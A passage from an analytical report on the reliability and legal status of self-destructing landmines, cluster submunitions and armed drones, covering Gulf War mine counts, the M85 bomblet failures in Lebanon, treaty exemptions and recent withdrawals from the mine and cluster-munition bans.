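The Pentagon claimed that self-destruction worked in 99.99% of mines and the battery backup in more than 99.999%. Over 14 years, engineers had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground and found none live afterwards. With 95% confidence, that many tests without a failure show only that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 22,000. In 2020, the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* put the chance of a mine staying active at 6 in a million. Confirming that figure through testing alone, at the same confidence, would take about 500,000 tests without a failure.

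### The mines left in Kuwait

After the war, Kuwait split its battlefields into seven sectors and hired companies to clear them. The American firm Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS) had more than 500 staff, including about 150 retired US bomb-disposal specialists. It reported finding 1,977 unexploded American scatterable mines in its sector of about 3,100 square kilometres. US forces had used 117,634 of these mines in the whole war, many of them in Iraq. At the claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 12 of that total should have failed to self-destruct.

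The Department of Defense objected that CMS had misidentified some of the mines it found. The firm reported 746 artillery-fired anti-tank mines of one type, but US forces had fired only 432 of them, which is a serious flaw in the count. GAO pointed out, however, that the department offered no better data, and that its own programme manager for mines had visited the clearance work and judged the records accurate. Even without any artillery-fired mines, the count includes 1,046 Gators, the air-dropped type that made up nearly all of the mines used. That is about 90 times the number expected from the claimed failure rate.

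However, some unexploded mines may never have armed, so their timers may never have started. In tests of the Gator, 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived the landing failed to arm. US aircraft dropped 27,535 Gator anti-personnel mines, so arming failures alone could have left nearly 1,400 on the ground, more than the 841 that CMS found. The Pentagon's figure could therefore be right for armed mines but a poor predictor of how many unexploded mines a clearance team will find.

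Former CMS employees, most of them bomb-disposal experts, thought the mines had failed to self-destruct as designed and might explode if disturbed. More than a year after the war, they had encountered what they took to be Gators exploding for no apparent reason, perhaps because of the desert heat, even though the batteries should have been dead for months. In one test, an anti-tank mine failed to explode when triggered but activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

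According to the Army's own 1998 field manual, 2–5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is 200 to 500 times the Pentagon's claimed rate of 1 in 10,000. A study in 2000 found dud rates above 7% for one version of the artillery-fired anti-tank mine and above 10% for another. According to Army manuals, these mines are also less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and vegetation. The CMS count is too uncertain to yield a failure rate, but the Pentagon's figure is hard to believe outside a proving ground. Bomblet failure rates show a similar gap between tests and combat.

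### Danger to the user's own troops

Even a timer that works perfectly does not protect soldiers who reach the mine before it runs out. The ground offensive in 1991 lasted 100 hours, so a mine on the 15-day setting could stay active throughout. According to an Army report that GAO cites, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units manoeuvred through minefields they did not know existed. A unit that did not know a minefield's location and timer setting could not go round it or wait for it to expire.

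A joint review by the services found that commanders were "afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines" because the mines might kill their own troops or slow them down. Bomb-disposal teams waited 22 days before approaching unexploded Gators, which is longer than an advancing army can wait. That period was the longest timer setting plus about half as long again for safety.

It is unclear whether US mines caused any US casualties. The US military services attributed 81 of their 1,364 casualties to land mines, 35 to Iraqi mines and 46 to unidentified mines. The Department of Defense correctly stressed that there was no evidence that US mines had caused any of the casualties, but the records were too poor to rule it out.

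The services also had no evidence that the mines had killed an Iraqi soldier, destroyed a vehicle or slowed a unit. The mines could still have been useful. Seeing them on a road might have made a missile crew turn back, and American forces would probably have no record of it.

After the war, military reviews proposed scatterable mines that commanders could turn on and off to open a lane for their own troops. A timer cannot do this because someone must set it before anyone knows when the troops will arrive.

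### Ten per cent, then one in a thousand

The 1996 limits in *Amended Protocol II* apply to all remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, meaning those that arrive by aircraft, artillery, rocket or similar means. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation feature as a backup, and at most one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

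The protocol does not set a separate limit for the backup, but the other two imply one:

*share still working = share that fail to self-destruct × share of those in which the backup also fails*

*0.001 = 0.10 × 0.01*

If an army lays 10,000 mines and 1,000 fail to self-destruct, no more than 10 may still work after 120 days, so the backup may fail in at most 1% of those 1,000.

If the backup fails in 1% of ordinary mines, the design complies only if the two mechanisms fail independently, so that a mine with a broken timer is no more likely than any other to have a faulty backup. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 mines have a defect that disables both mechanisms, and that the backup fails in 1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then about 1.5%. Multiplying that by the 10% self-destruct failure rate gives 15 working mines, but there would actually be about 60, made up of the 50 defective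 ones and roughly 10 of the other 950 that failed to self-destruct. The protocol limits the combined result, so this design would leave about six times as many working mines as allowed.

A shared fault can also make a mine safer. If a hard landing disconnects the battery, the mine can't self-destruct, but it can't fire normally either. Cold might make a mine more dangerous, because a battery too cold to run the self-destruction circuit might recover in the spring, and cold also slows the chemical decay that is supposed to drain it. The only reliable check is to test how many mines that failed to self-destruct, ideally after a realistic landing, still work after 120 days.

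The protocol's 10% limit on self-destruction failures is loose, at a thousand times the failure rate that the Pentagon claimed for its own mines. Had the protocol existed during the Gulf War, when US forces used 27,967 anti-personnel mines, it would have allowed almost 2,800 of them to remain after 30 days and 28 to keep working after 120. The limits also cover only "activated" mines, which leaves out those that never armed but still contain explosive. They govern how a state designs and builds its mines, much as the 1907 rule for unanchored mines did. States can report on how they meet the technical requirements, but the protocol does not oblige them to publish test results.

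The 1996 rules set no numerical limits on failure for anti-vehicle mines. Those delivered by aircraft or artillery must have self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a backup, but only "to the extent feasible". Three-quarters of the mines the United States used in the Gulf War were anti-tank mines.

The protocol is stricter about records, requiring anyone who scatters mines to record the mines' estimated location, number, type and self-destruction times. The unrecorded Gator missions would have been illegal under those rules.

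### Whether mines that end themselves deserve an exemption

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa Treaty, bans all anti-personnel mines. Its definition covers any mine set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, regardless of how long the mine lasts, so even one with a four-hour timer is illegal. In the final negotiations, the United States sought an exemption for the anti-personnel mines it packs alongside anti-tank mines, as in the Gator system. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

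The military case for mines is that they let a smaller force slow a larger one or steer it to where other weapons can hit it. In a memorandum, the Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adds that mines do this with fewer soldiers and less ammunition. Supporters of an exemption accept that mines can kill civilians for decades, but blame persistent mines, meaning those not designed to self-destruct and self-deactivate.

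A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a persistent mine stays live for 20 years, or 7,300 days. Of 1,000 self-destructing mines, suppose 980 last 15 days, 19 last until their batteries die on day 120, and one lasts 20 years. The self-destructing mines then stay live for about 24 days on average, around a three-hundredth as long as the persistent mine.

Opponents such as Amnesty International USA reply that self-destructing mines are "equally indiscriminate" while they last, because the victim triggers them. The mines' first days may also be the most dangerous, since civilians are then fleeing across unmarked fields. Armies can also scatter far more mines than they can lay by hand, and one Gator bomb releases 94. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, adds that American stocks date from 1997 or earlier, so their failure rates are unpredictable and often unknown.

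The calculation also leaves out clearance. A farmer may not dare to plough a field until a crew has searched it for mines that failed to switch themselves off.

The treaty does not explain why it makes no exception. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), campaigners wanted a complete ban after watching the CCW talks, where every state had to agree, produce only modest limits. A complete ban is also easier to verify, because an inspector who finds an anti-personnel mine in a member's arsenal generally needs to know only whether the treaty permits it for training. Under an exemption, any army could claim that its mines switch themselves off, and hardly anyone could check, because an inspector would have to test hundreds or thousands of mines to learn whether one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

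The strength of the argument for exempting self-destructing mines depends on what an army would otherwise use. They would clearly be better for civilians if the alternative were persistent mines. But members of the treaty had given up both kinds, so for them an exemption would have meant more mines.

### Mines return to Europe and Iran

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all near Russia, have decided that they need anti-personnel mines and have left the Mine Ban Treaty, Global Rift reported, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect on 20 February 2026. That leaves 162 members. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Ukraine is still a member but says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war. The other members rejected this, and the treaty does not allow a country to withdraw while it is in an armed conflict, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries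 Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

The five countries that left are still parties to the 1996 protocol, as are Russia, Ukraine and the United States, so its limits now matter more. Under the protocol, an army may hand-lay persistent anti-personnel mines, which have no off-switch, if it fences, marks and monitors the area and clears the mines before leaving. If an enemy attack makes this impossible, the army is excused from those duties until it regains the ground. A Finnish or Polish minefield could therefore comply in peacetime but lose its guards and fences in an invasion, and the mines would have no mechanism to disable them.

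American policy has changed with each recent administration. In 2022, the Biden administration aligned its policy on using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula with key parts of the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024). Two years later, Biden nevertheless approved sending such mines to Ukraine (Mutalov, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, 2024). In December 2025, the Department of War replaced the 2022 policy with interim rules that set no geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances.

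The interim rules are stricter than the protocol in requiring every activated American mine, including anti-tank and hand-laid ones, to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days, with self-deactivation as a backup. Like the protocol, however, they set no maximum failure rate for anti-tank mines. They also encourage the services to buy systems that commanders can activate when a threat appears and deactivate when it passes, much as the reviews after the Gulf War had proposed. As with Stuart Russell's proposal for drones, keeping the mines off until they receive a signal would be safest, but jamming could then disable them.

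The United States has used Gator mines again, apparently for the first time since 1991. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in March 2026 four munitions experts identified as American the anti-tank mines photographed near the Iranian city of Shiraz, about three miles from a missile site. According to Common Dreams, one man reportedly died when he picked up a mine that had landed near his car. If the mine's self-destruct timer was still running, it had not malfunctioned, and a more reliable self-destruct mechanism would not have saved him.

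The bomb normally also carries anti-personnel mines, but nobody had reported finding any in Iran. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) suggests the military may have removed them to protect civilians. Doing so would also have left only mines that the protocol's numerical limits do not cover.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the most since 2020. The total does not separate self-destructing mines from persistent ones, so it cannot be used to settle the argument over an exemption.

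### A mine that detects footsteps

The POM-3 is a Russian anti-personnel mine that rockets can scatter. Ukrainian clearance teams found examples near Kharkiv in March 2022. Its seismic sensor detects the vibration of footsteps, and the mine throws an explosive charge into the air when someone comes close. It reportedly self-destructs after 8 or 24 hours. Reports that its electronics can distinguish people from animals are plausible, but footsteps do not show whether a person is a soldier.

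The POM-3 is clearly an anti-personnel mine under both treaties, because a footstep counts as the "presence" or "proximity" of a person. It is also an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Russia is bound only by the 1996 limits, and there seem to be no public results from independent tests of whether the mine meets them.

The POM-3's sensor needs electricity, so in principle the mine cannot detect anyone once the battery is dead, whereas a mechanical pressure mine can work for decades. While the battery lasts, a POM-3 whose timer has failed is unusually dangerous to the people sent to remove it, because walking towards it may set it off. The protocol forbids mines designed to explode in response to a common mine detector, but has no such rule for mines that respond to the footsteps of the person carrying the detector.

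### Whether a waiting drone is a mine

Drone pilots on both sides in Ukraine land small armed drones beside roads and wait for a vehicle to pass. Sitting on the ground uses much less power than hovering, so the drone can wait for hours. If the drone has a fibre-optic cable, the pilot can keep watching through its camera.

*Amended Protocol II* defines a mine as a munition "placed under, on or near the ground" and meant to be "exploded by the presence, proximity or contact" of a vehicle or person. A drone beside a road meets the first half of that definition, but whether it meets the second half depends on what triggers its attack.

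If a pilot watches the road and decides when to strike, the drone is probably not a mine, because a vehicle's presence does not set it off. The protocol also covers "other devices", including bombs detonated by remote control, but only if they are "manually-emplaced". A drone that flew to the roadside hardly fits that description, though a lawyer could argue that the pilot placed it there by hand from a distance. Even if neither category applies, the general law on attacks does, including the duty to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The pilot can comply by choosing not to strike. The same control would let friendly vehicles through, which the Gulf War commanders wanted.

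A drone that stays where it landed and explodes when its own sensor detects a vehicle is a mine, however it got there. The way it arrived does affect whether it counts as "remotely delivered", a term that covers mines delivered by artillery, missiles or "similar means" and mines dropped from an aircraft. A drone that carries its own warhead to the spot is similar enough to a missile that the term should apply.

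The hardest case is a drone that wakes when its sensor detects a vehicle, takes off, finds the vehicle with its camera and dives. The best test of whether it is a mine is whether a person decides to attack after the target appears. If nobody does, the vehicle's arrival starts a sequence that ends in an explosion, and a family driving past faces the same danger as from a mine, or perhaps a greater one, because the drone can chase them. Taking off first does not rule this out, since the POM-3 also leaves the ground before it explodes and nobody doubts that it is a mine. Calling the drone a mine does stretch the words "exploded by", however, and a government that uses such drones would surely contest it. It could argue that the drone is a loitering munition at rest, since it explodes because it has selected and hit a target, not because someone came near.

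The Mine Ban Treaty would prohibit such a drone only if its maker designed it to explode in response to people. The ban should cover a drone that attacks anything that moves, but it would not cover one programmed to attack vehicles, just as it does not cover anti-tank mines.

Classifying waiting drones as mines would do little to improve their off-switches. A small drone's battery lasts hours or days, so nearly all of these drones would stop working long before the 120-day limit, though their warheads would remain. It would change record-keeping and clearance more. Users would have to record where each drone landed, warn civilians where circumstances permitted and, after the fighting, clear the drones from areas they controlled. For areas they no longer controlled, they would have to hand over their records, which clearance teams could use to find live warheads.

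## Bomblets that destroy themselves or seek targets: Lebanon, Iraq, Yemen and the 2008 treaty

The Pentagon based its failure rates for self-destructing mines on proving-ground tests and disputed the count from Kuwait. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) is a more careful count of the M85 submunitions that failed to explode after Israel fired them into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006. It appeared while governments were negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans submunitions like the M85 but permits a few that seek their own targets.

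### A bomblet with a second fuze

The M85 is a small submunition, or bomblet, that weighs 292 grams. One type of artillery shell Israel used scatters 49 of them. Each should explode on impact, but if it doesn't, a burning fuze should set it off a few seconds later. Israel Military Industries added this second fuze because American bomblets without one left so many duds.

By 2007 the M85 had a reputation as the most reliable bomblet. Britain and some other governments wanted the new treaty to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism. Others suggested allowing any bomblet with a failure rate below a set limit, such as 1%. British commanders who used M85s around Basra, in Iraq, in 2003 had assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. The manufacturer quoted 0.06%, but it counted only armed duds, which it called "hazardous". King and colleagues counted every bomblet that landed without exploding, armed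 or not, and "dud" has that wider meaning below.

### Counting duds in southern Lebanon

To calculate the failure rate, the investigators needed to know how many bomblets had landed and how many of those were duds. Israel had not released the first number, so they worked it out from the wreckage. Each shell had carried 49 bomblets and left an empty casing and a base section on the ground. The team analysed six sites in detail. At four of them, a clearance crew searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil and recorded the position of every dud.

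Three sites had clear enough evidence to calculate a failure rate. At one near the village of Aytarun, the team found 19 duds from at most four shells, which would have held 196 bomblets. A second site nearby had 17 duds from three shells, and one in Bafliyah had 6 from a single shell. Together, the three sites had 42 duds out of 392 bomblets, or nearly 11%.

The sample was only eight shells, and the sites came from a list of places where someone had reported unexploded bomblets, which excluded strikes that left none. At another site, the Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance charity, estimated a failure rate of only 1.5–3%, but its search was brief and it expected to have missed some bomblets. King and colleagues do not present 10% as the average for all the M85s used in Lebanon.

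Still, the selection of sites can hardly explain so many duds if the 1% claim is correct. If each bomblet had an independent 1% chance of failing, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. The investigators also excluded shells that had not opened properly. In Bafliyah, three of these had left another 43 duds, which were just as dangerous to the people who farmed there.

The evidence from Basra is weaker but similar. British forces fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq, mostly around that city. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there, remembered finding two to four duds per shell. That rate would mean 4,000 to 8,000 duds, compared with about 760 at the rate the commanders had assumed.

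In April 2007 a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata disturbed an M85 while working in her garden, and it killed her. Five months later, Naemah Ghazi, 48, was picking vegetables in Blida when one exploded under her feet, ten metres from her back door (Murray (2007), in *LEBANON*). She survived with leg injuries.

### What the trials had tested

Norway also owned M85s, and in 2006 its forces fired 9,408 of them onto a test range. They counted 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.1%. That seems to support the makers' claims, but it is weak evidence about the self-destruct fuze, because the main fuze caused nearly all the explosions. The main fuze works by impact, and the range's flat, hard gravel is ideal for it. The self-destruct fuze came into play in only 35 bomblets and worked in 26 of them, or 74%. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 88%. Without it,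 the overall failure rate would have been 1.4% instead of 1.1%.

The failure rate was higher, at 2.3%, when the British army tested its own M85s in Norway in 2005. The Ministry of Defence combined this with the 0.74% from its acceptance tests and announced a rate of 1.9%. This average depends on how many bomblets were in each trial, and it may not match the failure rate in any situation where an army would use them.

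King and colleagues suggest several reasons why the M85 did so much worse in Lebanon. A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which can damage the bomblets. In the Norwegian trial, the failure rate was 0.9% with the weaker charge and 1.5% with the stronger one, and some Israeli guns could fire with an even stronger charge. Israel's bomblets were also six or seven years older than Norway's, and crews make more mistakes in combat than on a range. The M85 could well do even worse elsewhere, because most of the ground in Lebanon was hard, the weather was good and the Israeli gunners were professionals under little fire.

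Even a trial in realistic conditions has to be large to support a strong claim. Suppose a maker wants to show that a fuze works at least 99.9% of the time. If its true reliability is exactly 99.9%, the chance that *n* fuzes in a row all work is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the maker needs a run of successes so long that a fuze no better than this would manage it only 5% of the time:

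*0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995*

So the maker needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a single failure raises the number to 4,742. A claim of 99% reliability needs 299 tests without a failure. If the M85's self-destruct fuze had worked all 35 times in Norway, the trial would have supported a claim of only about 92%.

These calculations allow only for chance. Three thousand tests on gravel without a failure are good evidence of how the fuze performs there, but they cannot be used to calculate how much worse it will perform in an olive grove.

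### Faults that disable both fuzes

As with self-destructing mines, multiplying the failure rates of two mechanisms works only if they fail independently, and the M85's two fuzes don't. The bomblet arms itself as it falls, and if it does not finish arming, neither fuze can work. Both fuzes also rely on the same detonator. The sum is therefore:

*share of duds = share that never arm + share that arm but in which both fuzes fail*

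In the Norwegian trial, 1.1% of the bomblets failed, leaving 104 duds. Of these, 95 had never armed, so the self-destruct fuze could not destroy them. A perfect self-destruct fuze would have reduced the failure rate only to 1.0%.

In Lebanon, about half the duds had armed, so roughly 5% of all the bomblets armed but exploded neither on impact nor through the backup. If the backup worked three-quarters of the time there, as in Norway, the main fuze must have failed in about a fifth of the bomblets, a high rate for hard ground. Dead detonators are a simpler explanation, and King and colleagues also suspect a faulty explosive component in the armed duds. If 5% of the detonators in a batch are dead, 5% of the bomblets will fail however good the two fuzes are, and testing bomblets from another batch would not reveal the fault.

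Mud or snow can cushion a bomblet's landing so that the main fuze does not fire, but the M85's backup, a burning fuze, does not need an impact. In a design whose backup timer started on impact, soft ground could stop both mechanisms from working. If mud made the main fuze fail in 20% of armed bomblets and everything else worked as it did in Norway, the M85's backup would reduce the duds from about 21% to 6%, which is still far above the 1% that governments were discussing.

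The M85 failed less often than the older American bomblets that made up most of what Israel fired. The mine action centre in southern Lebanon thought 25% was a realistic failure rate for all types combined. King and colleagues could not determine how much of the M85's advantage came from the second fuze and how much from better manufacturing.

A bomblet that never armed can still explode. Norwegian researchers put 133 unarmed duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport, and 32 of them exploded. The manufacturer's figure of 0.06% left out all unarmed duds. The self-destruct fuze also makes clearance harder, because it gives a dud a second way to go off by accident.

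### Forty warheads looking for vehicles

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is a bomb that the American company Textron made. It releases ten canisters, each of which releases four small warheads, according to a company datasheet that Human Rights Watch cites. As it falls, each warhead searches for something like an armoured vehicle, then explodes above it and drives a jet of metal downwards. No person chooses the vehicle, so the warhead fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, although its search is very short.

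A warhead that finds no vehicle is supposed to destroy itself. Textron advertised two self-destruct modes and a timer that would disable any warhead left over, "leaving a clean battlefield", as Truthout's *Meet the US Firm Whose Internationally Banned Cluster Bombs Are Killing Civilians* reported. American policy allowed cluster munitions to be exported only if they left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, and in 2011 the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales advised that Textron's weapon was the only one to qualify.

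According to a Human Rights Watch text republished by Human Wrongs Watch as *Yemen* (2015), the Pentagon ordered 1,300 of the bombs for Saudi Arabia in August 2013. The bombs would contain 52,000 warheads, so even a 1% failure rate would leave 520 unexploded.

Saudi Arabia led a coalition that began bombing Yemen in March 2015. Human Rights Watch found evidence that at least three attacks between April 2015 and February 2016 left canisters on the ground with warheads still attached (Eurasia Review's *Yemen*). Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this, because the number of bombs dropped is not public and failures are easier to find than successes. But a single canister that keeps its four warheads is enough to reach the 1% limit for ten bombs, which hold 400 warheads in total.

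The self-destruct modes and the timer are all inside the warhead, and they probably start only when it leaves the canister. If so, a stuck canister disables all three, much as incomplete arming disables both fuzes of the M85. Warheads that share a canister could then fail together, so testing 40 warheads from one bomb would not be the same as running 40 independent tests.

American forces first used the weapon in combat in Iraq in 2003, but nobody seems to have published a count of the warheads that failed there. The M85 figures from Basra are better evidence from that war, though they are rough and cover a much simpler bomblet.

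The February 2016 attack hit the quarry of a cement factory in Amran, where Human Rights Watch documented a failed canister with two warheads attached. Lorries and diggers work in quarries, so even a warhead that works as designed could destroy a civilian lorry and kill the driver. Textron announced later that year that it would stop making the weapon.

### The five conditions in Article 2(2)(c)

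The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) excludes weapons that meet all five of its conditions from the definition of a cluster munition. The two best-known weapons excluded this way are the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, both 155-millimetre artillery shells. Each carries two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles as they fall.

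| Condition | M85 shell | Sensor Fuzed Weapon | SMArt 155 and BONUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Fails (49) | Fails (40) | Pass (2) |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Fails (0.29 kg) | Fails | Pass |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Fails | Passes | Pass |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Fails (burning fuze) | Passes | Pass |
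| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Fails | Passes | Pass |

The limit on numbers probably does the most to protect civilians. If a tenth of the submunitions fail, 1,000 M85 shells leave 4,900 duds, while 1,000 shells with two submunitions each leave 200. Even if all the submunitions in the second group failed, they would leave only 2,000. But the limit applies to each shell or bomb, so an army can still fire any number of them in one attack. The lack of a limit per attack would matter more for small armed drones released in large numbers.

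The minimum weight rules out bomblets small enough for a child to pocket, and it leaves room for a sensor and electronics. Duds are fewer and easier to see, but a heavier dud can contain much more explosive and cause a bigger blast if it goes off.

The condition about targets concerns what the designer intended, so a weapon meets it even if its sensor often misses. The wording does not require the sensor to tell a tank from a tractor. The condition excludes bomblets that only scatter over an area and can kill anyone in it. The convention is unusual in that a submunition's ability to find its own target can help make it legal.

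The requirements for electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation exclude burning fuzes like the M85's. Self-deactivation is meant for submunitions that fail to self-destruct, though it leaves their explosive in place.

None of the five conditions sets a maximum failure rate, whereas the 1996 treaty sets one for some mines. An inspector can count the submunitions, weigh one and check that it has the required components without firing any. King and colleagues had argued that states could never verify a limit such as 1%, because the results depend so heavily on the test. The negotiators avoided that problem, but they did not require makers to show that the electronics work.

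### Why states accepted it, and the objections

According to Article 2(2)(c), the conditions exist to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". A shell with two submunitions that aim at vehicles does much less of both kinds of harm than a shell with 49 that don't aim. The exemption was also practical, because several European armies had bought shells of the aiming kind or planned to, and some of those governments might not have joined a treaty that banned them.

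Armies could also use the shells in place of cluster munitions. Norway's defence research establishment, FFI (2007), studied the military value of these munitions and concluded that a mixture of ordinary shells and sensor-fuzed warheads would be clearly better. It found the warheads very expensive but effective enough to be worth the cost.

The 2008 treaty did not exempt bomblets like the M85. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and bomblets and published the 2007 study, said in a presentation that the study informed the negotiations. The study was not meant to settle the question of target-seeking weapons. It examined self-destruction as the only safeguard and expressly excluded weapons that combine it with others.

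Critics object that nobody has shown these safeguards to be reliable. To support a claim of 99% reliability, a maker would have to fire about 150 two-submunition shells without a dud, and a 99.9% claim would take about 1,500. King and colleagues thought that meaningful live testing would be prohibitively expensive for weapons like these. The weapon that failed in Yemen had a target sensor, electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation, which are three of the five conditions. It did not meet the other two, on number and weight, as supporters can point out, but using a few heavy submunitions only limits how many duds there can be and does not make the electronics more reliable.

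Another objection to the exemption is that the convention's duties to clear cluster munition remnants and assist victims do not cover duds from an exempt shell, because the convention does not count the shell as a cluster munition. The CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war still requires its parties to clear these duds, but its rules on victims are weaker and it sets no deadline for clearance, while the convention sets one of ten years.

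The exemption is defensible mainly because the numbers are small. The claims for the electronics would not justify it alone. Norwegian People's Aid, which has cleared submunitions in more than 20 countries, seems to accept a similar argument. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanied a new edition of the M85 study, rejected the idea that any maker could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat, yet listed sensor-fuzed weapons among the acceptable alternatives to cluster munitions.

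### Lithuania's withdrawal and the 2026 conference

Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the convention in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 (Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*). No country had left before. In its formal notice, Lithuania said that better safety and self-destruct mechanisms had reduced the humanitarian problem since 2008. Norwegian People's Aid replied that no new cluster munition on the market or in development changed the main conclusions of the M85 study. It added that even a 1% failure rate among the submunitions used in Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 duds.

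Better self-destruct mechanisms would also not protect most of the people now recorded as killed or injured by cluster munitions. There were at least 1,063 such casualties in 2025, one of the highest totals on record, according to a Cluster Munition Coalition report summarised by Mines Action Canada (2026). Attacks caused 946 of them and remnants caused 117, so a perfect mechanism could have prevented at most 11% of the recorded casualties. The share would probably be higher over a longer period, because duds can kill long after an attack that lasted minutes. In Laos they are still killing people after more than 50 years. Ukraine had 927 of the 2025 casualties, and many of its contaminated fields are too dangerous to farm while the war continues.

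The countries named in the report as users of cluster munitions are Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which is a member of the convention. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reported that three Iranian attacks on Israel in 2026 killed at least eight people. The investigators could not establish who used cluster munitions in May 2026 in Mali, which is a member.

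The convention has 112 members, and the report found no confirmed use by any of them since they joined. Support has weakened outside the convention. In December 2025, the United States voted for the first time against the annual United Nations resolution supporting it, and only Russia did the same. Israel has resumed producing cluster munitions under a three-year American contract. In August 2026, the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye through private companies, at least one of them from Bulgaria, a member of the convention (Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026)). The convention forbids members to transfer cluster munitions or help anyone else do so, and Bulgaria would have to explain how the deal complied.

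The treaty's members held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Laos is among the countries most heavily affected by cluster munitions (Xinhua's *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos*, 2026). The conference condemned any use of the weapons by anyone, according to a Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). The new five-year action plan goes further than earlier ones on climate and the environment (CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment*, 2026).

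The same official, Heng Ratana, who heads Cambodia's mine action centre, said that Thai forces had fired six to seven million submunitions into his country, including M85s. That would take at least 68,000 shells of the common American type, which holds 88 bomblets, so the figure seems high for a short border conflict. The duds are well documented. Clearance teams had recovered 120 in one province by early February (Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Recovers Over 100 Cluster Munitions in Border Demining Operation* (2026)), and Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026) records some as far as 30 kilometres from the border. Both sources mention M85s. But clearance crews in Lebanon also used that name for a nearly identical Israeli bomblet without a self-destruct fuze, so it is unclear whether the duds in Cambodia had self-destruct fuzes that failed or had none at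 all.

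## Swarms of very small armed drones and the proposals to limit them

The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a target-seeking shell only if it carries fewer than ten submunitions. No treaty sets a similar limit on how many small armed drones an army may release together. People worried about vast numbers of tiny weapons before anyone could build them. Two German physicists, Jürgen Altmann and Dieter Suter, have since proposed limits on both size and number.

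### From nanotechnology to small drones

In the early 2000s, this worry was part of the debate over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In a widely read 2000 essay, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that small groups might soon be able to cause destruction on a scale that had previously required a state. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American group founded in 2002, warned that molecular factories could make tiny weapons in enormous numbers. It also warned of "nano-litter", lost devices too small to collect.

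Molecular factories were never built, but engineers shrank ordinary electronics, largely for smartphones. Altmann, who had written a book on military nanotechnology in 2006, returned to the subject with Suter in *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles* (2023). They found that armed drones a few centimetres across are possible in principle but could carry very little. Halving every dimension of a drone reduces its weight and payload to about an eighth. The Black Hornet, a reconnaissance helicopter that many armies use, weighs 33 grams, so any weapon on it could weigh only a few grams. In 2021 their database held 152 types of small drone. About two dozen were armed, and none of those was under 20 centimetres.

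They expect small drones to do little direct harm to the environment, but their test for this applies mainly to peacetime. The cable, batteries and live warheads in Ukrainian fields suggest that the old worry about litter was justified, though the devices are much larger than people had imagined.

### Demonstrations and combat

Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force, defines a swarm as multiple drones that share an objective and adjust their behaviour by communicating with each other, without a person directing them. If people coordinate all the drones, either live or by programming them in advance, he calls them "drones en masse". Many writers ignore this distinction. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, where people routinely apply it to large Shahed attacks.

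Armies have demonstrated swarms of more than a hundred drones. Altmann and Suter list these tests among others:

| Year | Country | Drones | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | United States | 103 | Unarmed Perdix drones made decisions together and flew in formation |
| 2017 | China | 119 | Fixed-wing drones flew as a group |
| 2020 | China | 48 | A truck launched armed loitering munitions |
| 2022 | United States | 40 | Armed quadcopters tested attack and defence |

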